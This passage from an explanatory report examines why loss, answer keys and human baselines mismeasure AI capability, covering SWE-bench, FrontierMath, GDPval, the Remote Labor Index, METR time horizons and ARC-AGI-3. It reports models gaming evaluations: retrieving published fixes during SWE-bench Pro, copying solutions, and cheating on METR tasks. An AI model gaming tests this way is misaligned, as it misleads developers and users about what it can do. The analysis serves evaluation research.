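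The copying failure in their theorem, where a model misses the single 1 at the end of a long row of 0s, has a different cause. In a common class of transformers, changing one input token affects the output less and less as the input gets longer, so a model that confidently copies a row of only 0s produces almost the same output for the row ending in 1. Further training on that string helps little, because the signal that would correct the model shrinks towards zero along with the loss.

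The proof assumes that the model always writes its most probable token. The researchers also tried the task on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. Its results were noisier but followed the same trend. As the row got longer, the model became less likely to copy the final 1, and the perplexities of the two strings got closer. The theorem shows that such inputs exist for every confident model of this kind, but not that they are common in practice.

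### Shrinking a finished model

Engineers often shrink a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets many parameters to zero. Many then check the shrunken model by computing its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. All the shrunken versions of a model share the same training data, tokeniser and design, so by the reasoning so far it should be fair to compare their losses.

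Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, shrank an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in six ways and tested it on ten financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the versions in the same order as their losses on classification tasks, such as judging the mood of a news item, but not on questions that required calculations from financial reports. One quantised version had better perplexity than another but did worse on all the numerical tasks. Pruning lowered the model's scores on these tasks by more than 40 points, and the worst-affected version failed to finish about 45% of its answers within the limit, often because it repeated itself or drifted off the subject. One pruned version kept much of its skill at classification but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single perplexity value cannot show.

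Similar rises in perplexity can accompany very different losses in a model's ability to define rare words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models on the definitions of 429 rare English words at various levels of quantisation. At the most severe level, about 2.6 bits per parameter, perplexity rose by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another. The first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. One small model had correctly defined *dirge* as a mournful song. After quantisation it no longer recognised the word, but it could still write a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

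Perplexity tended to rise more in models with more damage, so it remains useful as a warning. But a rare word makes up very little of a Wikipedia article, so forgetting its meaning adds almost nothing to the average loss. Singh and colleagues compared different models, so their result could have other explanations. Ye and colleagues started from a single model, so their study gives clearer evidence that the loss can misrank systems even when the training data are identical.

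### Prompts that the test text doesn't contain

All these failures involve models whose losses differ at least slightly. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with the same loss can also behave very differently. The researchers trained a small transformer on strings such as *ab* and *aabb*, which obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* follows a *b*. They then gave it beginnings that break the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still follow the first by completing them with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. It did so 43.7% of the time. Two other models, trained with additional helpful or harmful examples, reached the same minimal loss but followed the first rule at very different rates.

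The loss could not distinguish the three models because no string beginning with *abaa* occurs in the test data. A model could therefore reach the entropy exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and its behaviour on such a prompt would still be undetermined. Few prompts in ordinary language are impossible, but Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for prompts that are merely very rare. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In a simplified mathematical setting, they take a source of text that has this ability and construct another that lacks it but is as close to the first as you like in KL divergence. They do this by swapping only the two most likely continuations after a few very rare prompts.

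Neither result means that real training produces such models. The 43.7% suggests otherwise, because the ordinary transformer had often learned the first rule even though the loss didn't reward it for doing so on strange prompts. That ability came from the way transformers learn. Still, many of the capabilities people care about most, like solving a problem nobody has written about, involve prompts that are rare or absent in existing text.

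### Coverage: whether a good answer ever turns up

A developer can often let a model try more than once. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, also has the model make many attempts, and it makes the successful ones more likely. In both cases, whether the model ever produces a good answer matters more than what it usually writes.

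Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a quantity that measures this. Write π(y | x) for the probability of an answer y to a prompt x in the training data, and π̂(y | x) for its probability under the model. Then

Cov_N = the share of answers in the data for which π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) is at least N

Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model rarely underestimates the probability of an answer from the data by a factor of N or more. The average logarithm of the same ratio is the KL divergence, which is the excess loss on a whole answer. Averaging mixes many small errors with a few huge ones, while coverage counts only the errors too large for N attempts to make up for.

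In a hypothetical comparison of two models, every answer in the data is correct and a checker can recognise correct answers. Model A gives every correct answer a probability 7.4 times too low. Model B predicts perfectly on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives correct answers probabilities 22,000 times too low.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per answer (nats) | 2 | 1 |
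| Cov_64 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 attempt | 14% | 90% |
| Success with 64 attempts | 99.99% | 90% |

Model B has a lower loss than Model A and does far better with a single attempt at each prompt. With 64 attempts, A solves nearly all the prompts, while B still fails on the same tenth of them.

Coverage also reflects both weaknesses that the average loss did not show. When the probability of the decisive token falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the ratio for the whole text rises from about 1 to about 100, whether the text has ten tokens or 10,000. For the model that mostly writes noise, the ratio is nearly 100 for every document, so Cov_64 is 100%, the worst possible value. However, someone willing to draw several hundred documents would still get a few good ones.

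Chen and colleagues prove that a low KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For long answers this guarantee is useless. With an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL divergence of 50 nats, and N would need to be a 218-digit number to bring the bound down to 10%. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage ended up equally good at every length. KL also fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. KL and coverage predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor with many.

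The paper's main theorem explains how a model can learn good coverage while its loss is still poor. In the simplest example, a model learns from 100 tosses of a biased coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average. There is a 90% chance that the model sees only tails and concludes that heads is impossible. Its expected loss is then infinite, because heads can still occur, but its coverage is excellent, because the mistake affects only 0.1% of outcomes.

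The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data exactly, and applying it to a task also requires correct answers to be reasonably common in the data. In practice, nobody can compute coverage directly on human text, because π is unknown there. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing between saved versions of a model through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. In their experiments, this found better models than choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence.

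### When a lower loss can be trusted

The evidence that better prediction means more capability is strongest when a developer trains models of different designs or sizes on the same text. Loss should be measured per token only if the models share a tokeniser, and per character or byte otherwise. If the training data differ, the test text has to resemble the task of interest, and even then a small difference in loss may reflect differences between the data sets more than differences in capability.

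The models must also have gone through the same steps after pretraining. Huang and colleagues left chatbots out of their comparison because tuning turns a general predictor of text into a model that answers requests, so the model's loss on web pages no longer measures what the developer was trying to improve. Equal loss before tuning also doesn't guarantee equal results afterward. Du and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which models of different designs had the same pretraining loss but performed differently once tuned. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their forecast may fail for models trained with reinforcement learning or on machine-written text, because both change what the model is learning to predict. Loss therefore can't be used to compare most commercial chatbots, which differ in both their training data and their tuning.

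Finally, the tokens that decide whether the model succeeds need to be common in the test text. In the first example, a complete failure on one token in 10,000 raised the loss by as much as a 2% cut in GPT-4's training compute would. If one token in 100 were of that kind, any developer would notice the same failure, because it would raise the loss by 0.046 nats per token, as much as cutting the compute by a factor of almost seven.

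## What goes wrong when a person's answer is the answer key?

Average loss can hide a failure on the one token that matters, so developers also give models tasks and mark the results against an answer key. Under proxy (d), a person writes that key. One stored answer is enough for a question like 7 × 8, but most useful work has many good answers, and the key contains only one of them, sometimes with a mistake.

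### Counting shared words

This problem appeared early in machine translation. In 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with one or more human translations of the same text. It calculates the share of the machine's words that also occur in a human translation, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Translations that are too short lose points. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is a family of similar scores for summaries. The simplest is the share of words in the human summary that also occur in the machine's.

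Suppose the human translation of a sentence is "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much". One program writes "The panel turned down the plan because of its high price", and another writes "The committee accepted the proposal because it cost too much".

| Measure | "turned down the plan" | "accepted the proposal" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 3 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Matching pairs | 0 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
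| Matching runs of three | 0 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Matching runs of four | 0 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 30% | 90% |

The translation that reverses the meaning scores much higher. The example is extreme because researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole set of texts, so one unlucky sentence doesn't bring the score down to zero. BLEU could also tell the crude systems of the time apart, since a garbled translation shares few phrases with any good one.

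When the answer key is a single human translation, practically only a word-for-word copy gets full marks. A program that improves on the human's wording loses points for each improvement. Suppose the original said that a proposal would take too long, and the human misread it. A program that translates it correctly then scores lower than one that repeats the mistake. Training a model directly on BLEU or ROUGE adds further problems.

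### Tests written around one programmer's patch

Programming seems to avoid the problem, because one can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades models this way. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already resolved the request with a patch, a set of changes to the code, and written tests for it. The model gets the request and the old code but not the new tests. It succeeds if its changes pass those tests and the older ones that check that nothing else broke.

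Many tests were too specific and many requests were too vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting the score. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

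In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the request never mentioned. One request asked that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code take account of type hints, which are notes programmers write to state what kind of data a variable holds. The original patch did this with a new function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem just as well with a function called something else fails immediately.

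In another 26 tasks, the tests covered things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one programmer's patch fixed three separate problems in a function. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often made the described fix and still failed. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

Researchers who run the benchmark know that it depends on the original patch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the prompt tells models not to change the tests, because the result will be graded with the project's original tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a method throughout the program, including in the tests, and fail even though the change was sound.

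### The attainable maximum

The attainable maximum is the highest score that a fully capable system could get without reproducing errors in the answer key. If the 82 flawed tasks reject every correct solution and the other 418 are sound, the maximum is 418 / 500, or 83.6%. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. That would put the maximum between 90% and 95%.

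The figure of 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling, because a correct solution sometimes passes a flawed test. A programmer might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or notice the two other problems in the function and fix them as well. Write f for the share of flawed tasks and q for the chance that a correct solution passes one of them anyway. Then

attainable maximum = 1 − f(1 − q)

With f = 16.4% and q = 25%, the maximum is 87.7%. The maximum could also be lower than 83.6%, because OpenAI didn't recheck the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find.

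These flaws matter little for weak models. If one model solves 30% of the sound tasks and another 40%, and neither passes any flawed ones, they score 25% and 33%, which is the right order. High scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If it passed none of the flawed tasks, 82 of those failures came from faulty tests, and the model solved 97% of the sound tasks. If it passed all the flawed tasks, it solved only 77% of the sound ones. A developer who required 95% as proof of professional skill would have set an unreachable target, unless a model could pass about 70% or more of the flawed tasks.

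### Models that have seen the key

If a model was trained on the original patch, it can pass a flawed test more often than a skilled programmer would. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and many AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting named `edit_only`, which the request didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1.

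OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to probe three models from different companies for memorized material about every task, with up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a few words of one request. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a request and the new line of code from only the task's identification number.

Remembering the original patch especially helps a model when tests are narrow. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the system needed that capability to succeed. On a task that requires the name `get_annotation`, a model can pass by remembering the patch, without understanding the problem. Even a model that understands the problem perfectly will probably fail if it doesn't remember the name.

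A score above the attainable maximum is therefore a warning sign that the model may have seen the answers, but it may also have guessed the missing details well, or the auditors may have been too strict. A score below the maximum doesn't rule out memorisation. If the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82 flawed ones, they added 6.2 points to its score, and a model could gain that much and still score below 83.6%. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its examples show that the models remember some tasks, but it did not measure how many points came from memory.

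### A replacement with the same flaw

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic but come from the history of software projects in the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

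OpenAI reviewed 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. AI agents ran the tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Subtracting these shares from 100% gives 72.6% and 65.9%, but neither is the maximum attainable score. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes, so a correct solution still passes them. Lenient tests were the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. Leaving these tasks out of the broken shares brings the two reviews' figures much closer together.

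| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| May reject correct solutions | 170 | 180 |
| Attainable maximum if they always do | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The best score, 80.3%, is above both values. Even if that model solved every other task, it must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks (15%) or 36 of the 180 (20%). A good programmer who follows a project's naming habits might guess the missing details that often, so the score alone doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers. Estimates of how many tasks are flawed also vary. In a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader who had checked the entire set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the maximum between 76% and 85%, a range that includes 80.3%.

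There is more direct evidence that models looked up answers during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports an experiment by the code editor company Cursor in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

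If the blog's account is right, the model's score fell from well above the estimated maximum to slightly below it, and the model could have solved most of the tasks without help. Its score would have dropped to about 32% if it had needed the published fix every time it retrieved one.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find lenient tests, which accept bad solutions. Correcting an answer key only where models lose points tends to raise their scores, even if the key contains just as many errors in their favour.

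### Mistakes by expert mathematicians

A mathematics problem with a single right answer should be easier to mark. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so wording and style don't matter.

The key can still be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking the flags. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that, after the check, Epoch had corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had errors. In Tier 4, the hardest set, 19 of 50 problems had errors.

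If every one of these errors made the program reject the right answer, the highest possible score on the old version was 58% overall and 62% in Tier 4. The true limits were probably somewhat higher, because a badly worded problem may still lead a good mathematician to the intended answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led Tier 4 on the corrected version with 88%. An equally able system could have scored far lower on the old version, and readers would have blamed the whole shortfall on weak mathematics.

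The same post reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed much the same, as we would expect if the models had not learned the wrong answers. In that case, every model that correctly solves a problem whose listed answer is wrong loses a point, which lowers the scores of good models without changing their order much. The old scores were therefore enough to rank models, but not to show whether any had reached a threshold such as 90%.

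### Agreeing with the average of several people

For questions of judgement, researchers often use the average of several people's ratings as the answer key. Averaging makes the key more reliable, since individual errors partly cancel out, but it can also make a system look better than people when it isn't.

*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had people rate 1,200 figures from computer science papers from 1 to 10. At least three people rated each figure on up to five qualities, such as legibility and how well the figure matched its caption, and the researchers averaged the results. Their best AI judge, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within one point of the average rating for 93.4% of the figures. Pairs of human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time.

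The percentages are not comparable, because the model was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which varies less than the single rating each person was compared with. Suppose a very large group of people would give a figure an average rating of T, and each person's rating is T plus a personal deviation with variance σ². If the deviations are independent, the difference between two people's ratings has variance 2σ², while the difference between T and the average of three people's ratings has variance σ²/3. If a judge always answered T, the variance of its difference from the answer key would therefore be one-sixth of the variance of the difference between two people.

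If the deviations also follow a normal distribution, an agreement of 71.5% means that σ is about 0.66 points. The other values in the table follow from this.

| Comparison | Variance of the difference | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 2σ² | 71.5% (measured) |
| One person and the average of three others | 4σ²/3 | 81% |
| A judge who always answers T and the average of three people | σ²/3 | 99% |

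Comparing a person's answers with an average instead of another person's answers raises agreement by almost ten points, even though the person's judgement hasn't changed.

This still leaves a gap between 81% and the model's 93.4%, but a program that rates every figure 8.13, without looking at any of them, would close most of it. Deng and colleagues point out that this constant guess is within one point of the average rating 87.9% of the time. All the figures come from published papers and most are good, so their average ratings cluster around 8. They also compared each person's ratings with the average of the other people who rated the same figure, and found a typical error of 0.70 points. Against the full average, the constant guess has a typical error of 0.57 and the best model 0.42.

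The constant guess beats people because it has no personal deviation. By the same approximation, the figures' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about 0.5 around 8.13, while one person's rating tends to stray from a figure's average by 0.66. A person who studies a figure carefully but has slightly unusual standards therefore ends up further from the average than a program that ignores the figure. If 71.5% agreement counted as human level, a constant guess would be enough to reach it.

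The best model does use the figures, and its ratings have a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average ratings, whereas a constant can't rank anything. But predicting what people think on average isn't the same as judging better than they do. People disagreed most about whether a figure matched its caption, often because they differed on how much a caption should mention. If one person gives a caption 9 and another gives it 5, a model that answers 7 matches the average, but that doesn't show who is right. Deng and colleagues warn against reading their results as superhuman skill at checking captions. Showing such skill would require an answer key that isn't based on opinion, such as a list of errors the researchers had put into the captions.

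### Marking the human answers

Researchers can check an answer key by using it to grade the human answers. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for a benchmark of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has a rubric, a list of about ten weighted requirements for a good reply, such as directing the user to a suitable crisis service. Three language models decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each requirement. The clinicians' reference replies earned 98.7% of the available weight, compared with 88.4% for the best of 25 models and 71.4% for the median model.

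The check shows that a reply can meet almost all the requirements and that the judges recognise when one does, so impossible requirements don't explain the ten-point gap between the best model and the references. The best model also met every requirement in 40.4% of the conversations without having seen the rubrics.

But 98.7% is not a human baseline, as Rein and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians could see the rubric when they prepared the reference replies, while the models could not. The clinicians also revised 659 of the 718 references from a language model's drafts. The references they wrote from scratch scored slightly higher than the revised ones (99.5% against 98.6%), so a preference for machine writing among the judges does not appear to have raised the score.

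A high reference score also doesn't rule out the main flaw of SWE-bench, which is that some tests reject good alternative solutions. The original patches pass the tests that programmers wrote for them, including the test that imports `get_annotation`. Scoring those patches would have given nearly full marks and revealed none of the 49 narrow tests. Finding such tests requires good answers from people who haven't seen the key.

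Some of DistressBench's requirements may be too narrow in this sense. Every rubric requires a safety disclaimer because the drafting instructions included that requirement for every conversation. The median model met it only 8.3% of the time, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met it.

Rein and colleagues also showed models their own replies beside replies that met a requirement they had missed, and asked which was better to send. Of the weight the models lost, 85% was for requirements they could recognise when told about them but did not treat as making a reply better. The researchers leave open whether the clinicians or the models are right. They found that longer replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh, although meeting a requirement, such as mentioning a crisis line, can also make a reply longer.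 There is only weak evidence that the score follows clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, so a model might close the ten-point gap without clinicians thinking any better of its replies.

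## What goes wrong when people's work, time or success rate is the yardstick?

Proxy (e) replaces a fixed answer key with a comparison to people who do the same tasks as the AI system. The comparison can use the quality of their work, the time they take or how often they succeed. A good solution no longer fails just because it differs from the stored one. But the score depends on which people did the tasks and under what conditions, so two careful benchmarks can give opposite impressions of the same model.

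### Two comparisons with professionals' work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from people and AI systems, taking over an hour for each comparison. They rated the work of the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

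The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers. One project requires a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

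Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, set the two benchmarks side by side.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Devised by professionals | Real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score when introduced (autumn 2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
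| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The gap remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest setting and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, 2.5% on the RLI.

Brand and Burnham point to the RLI's longer projects and to models' general weakness at work that isn't text. The second reason is probably more important. Models did win less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but within the RLI their success rate is no lower for projects that take humans longer.

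Poor tools may have contributed. In the first round, the agents had one hour per project, and some worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop doesn't run. The developers later installed more software and gave the agents much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

GDPval's graders chose the better of two deliverables, but the one that lost may still be usable. When other experts reviewed tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called about 3% of the failures catastrophic. A win rate counts all these losses equally, so it doesn't show how serious they were.

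GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, while the RLI's evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the RLI's standard is clearer. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

### Where parity lies

Human level on GDPval is slightly above 50%, because the score counts ties as well as wins. A model as good as the professionals wins as often as it loses, so it scores 50% plus half the tie rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which holds the record in the table at 74%, had 60% wins and 14% ties. At that tie rate parity is 57%, so the model was well above it.

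On the RLI, 100% is too high a mark for human level for the same reason. A second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse work than the first, and evaluators would mark the worse work as a failure. Finding human level on either benchmark would require giving the tasks to a second set of professionals and grading their work the same way.

A model could score above parity on GDPval and still be unable to do the whole job, because the prompts contain all the information needed, whereas employees often have to find out what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

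*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that staff at Epoch, a research institute, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch is only one employer, but its standard is closer than a win rate to what people usually mean by doing a job.

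### Better set-ups and cheaper judges

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score on the RLI to 15.8%. A better set-up may explain part of the rise. Each model now had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent criticised its work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models.

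An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the next model's 8.3%.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about as many projects by four older systems as human evaluators had, roughly 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The threshold set on weaker systems was too lenient for these stronger ones, although the judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

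One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge can go wrong. The project required a floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model delivered with it was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

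### The length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in human time. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They take the time t that skilled people need for each task, mostly in software, and record whether a model succeeds. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

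p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With invented values of 4 hours for h and 1 for b, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. For a developer who needs 80% reliability, the relevant horizon is therefore one hour rather than four.

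The scale has no maximum score, so a model can't saturate it as long as there are longer tasks to add. But building long tasks and paying people to do them is expensive. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five. The other lengths were estimates. Since the curve depends only on the ratio t / h, doubling every estimated length would double the horizon without any change in the model.

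The horizon is also unstable when a model fails few of the long tasks. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. To see how the range can be so wide, suppose a model attempts many 16-hour tasks and solves 50% honestly, cheats on 45% and fails 5%. With b = 1, the horizon is 16 hours times the ratio of successes to failures.

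| How cheating counts | Successes : failures | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50 : 50 | 16 hours |
| Not at all | 50 : 5 | 160 hours |
| As success | 95 : 5 | 304 hours |

More data would not settle which row is right. If the question is whether a user can rely on the model to do the task, cheating should count as a failure. But a model that cheats when it can might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so the first row may understate its ability.

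Human time is a useful yardstick only if it also predicts which tasks are difficult for AI systems. According to the Center for AI Safety, it does so in coding but not in the RLI, where success rates are flat or rise slightly with human time. If a model's success rate stays at 16% however long the tasks take people, it never crosses 50%, so the model has no 50% time horizon. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A ten-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that the model can do ten-hour tasks in other kinds of work.

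### Puzzles that people can solve

The third design uses people's success rate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve every one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" this benchmark with 99.9%. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also measured 62.7% for the same model.

The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the test and controls, among other things, how much of its earlier play the model can still see. The lower score is from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The higher score is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

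The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, but it is harder to say which harness is right for comparing Astra with people. People can remember their moves, so it seems fair to let a model use a system that keeps track of its own. However, someone has to decide which aids are part of that system and which are outside help. Depending on that decision, Astra has either practically reached the human level of 100% or clearly missed it.

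The 100% also needs a closer look. That people can solve every game doesn't tell us how many games any one person solves. Suppose five people attempt a long list of puzzles and solve 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of them, independently of each other. "Human level" could then mean any of these:

| Standard | Score |
|---|---|
| The average person | 60% |
| The best person | 80% |
| At least one of the five succeeds | 99% |

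A model that solves 75% is better than most of these people but far below the group's combined result. The last standard is useful for showing that every puzzle is solvable, but as a threshold for an individual system it is much stricter than its name suggests, because none of the five people would meet it.

### Who the people are

Experts set a higher standard than people in general, but it can still be lower than one expects. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) cites GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average only about 70%. Leading models have long passed that figure, but calling this superhuman science would be misleading, because answering test questions is a small part of what scientists do.

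Pay and tools also affect how well people score. A freelancer with a client to satisfy has a reason to finish a tedious job, but an unpaid volunteer may give up on a question they could have answered, which makes human level look easier to reach. In the RLI's first round, freelancers had an advantage because they could use Photoshop and agents on the Linux desktop could not.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025 and published recommendations with a reporting checklist. The problems they found, as Romero and colleagues summarise them, include small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models taking different versions of a test, and results without a margin of error. That margin can be wide. If five out of ten people solve a task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%, so we can't tell from that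 sample whether a model that succeeds 60% of the time is above or below human level.

### A scale based on everyone

Romero and colleagues want to replace these shifting comparison groups with a single one, the population of the world. They define the difficulty of a question by the share p of all people who would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI system gets a separate level for each capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, so it can be far above most people in one and below them in another.

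One of their examples is from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils are told that a man's steps per minute divided by his step length in metres is about 140, and they have to work out how fast Bernard walks if his steps are 0.80 metres long. (He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour.) Only 19% of the pupils got this right. A model that answers correctly has done what most of them could not, but an engineer would find the problem easy.

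The PISA result still says nothing direct about the rest of the world, which includes small children and adults who left school decades ago. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models the question, its success rate and a description of the pupils, and had the models estimate the rate for everyone. They used these estimates to calibrate the scales, which had originally assumed a base of 10 throughout. The results differed widely:

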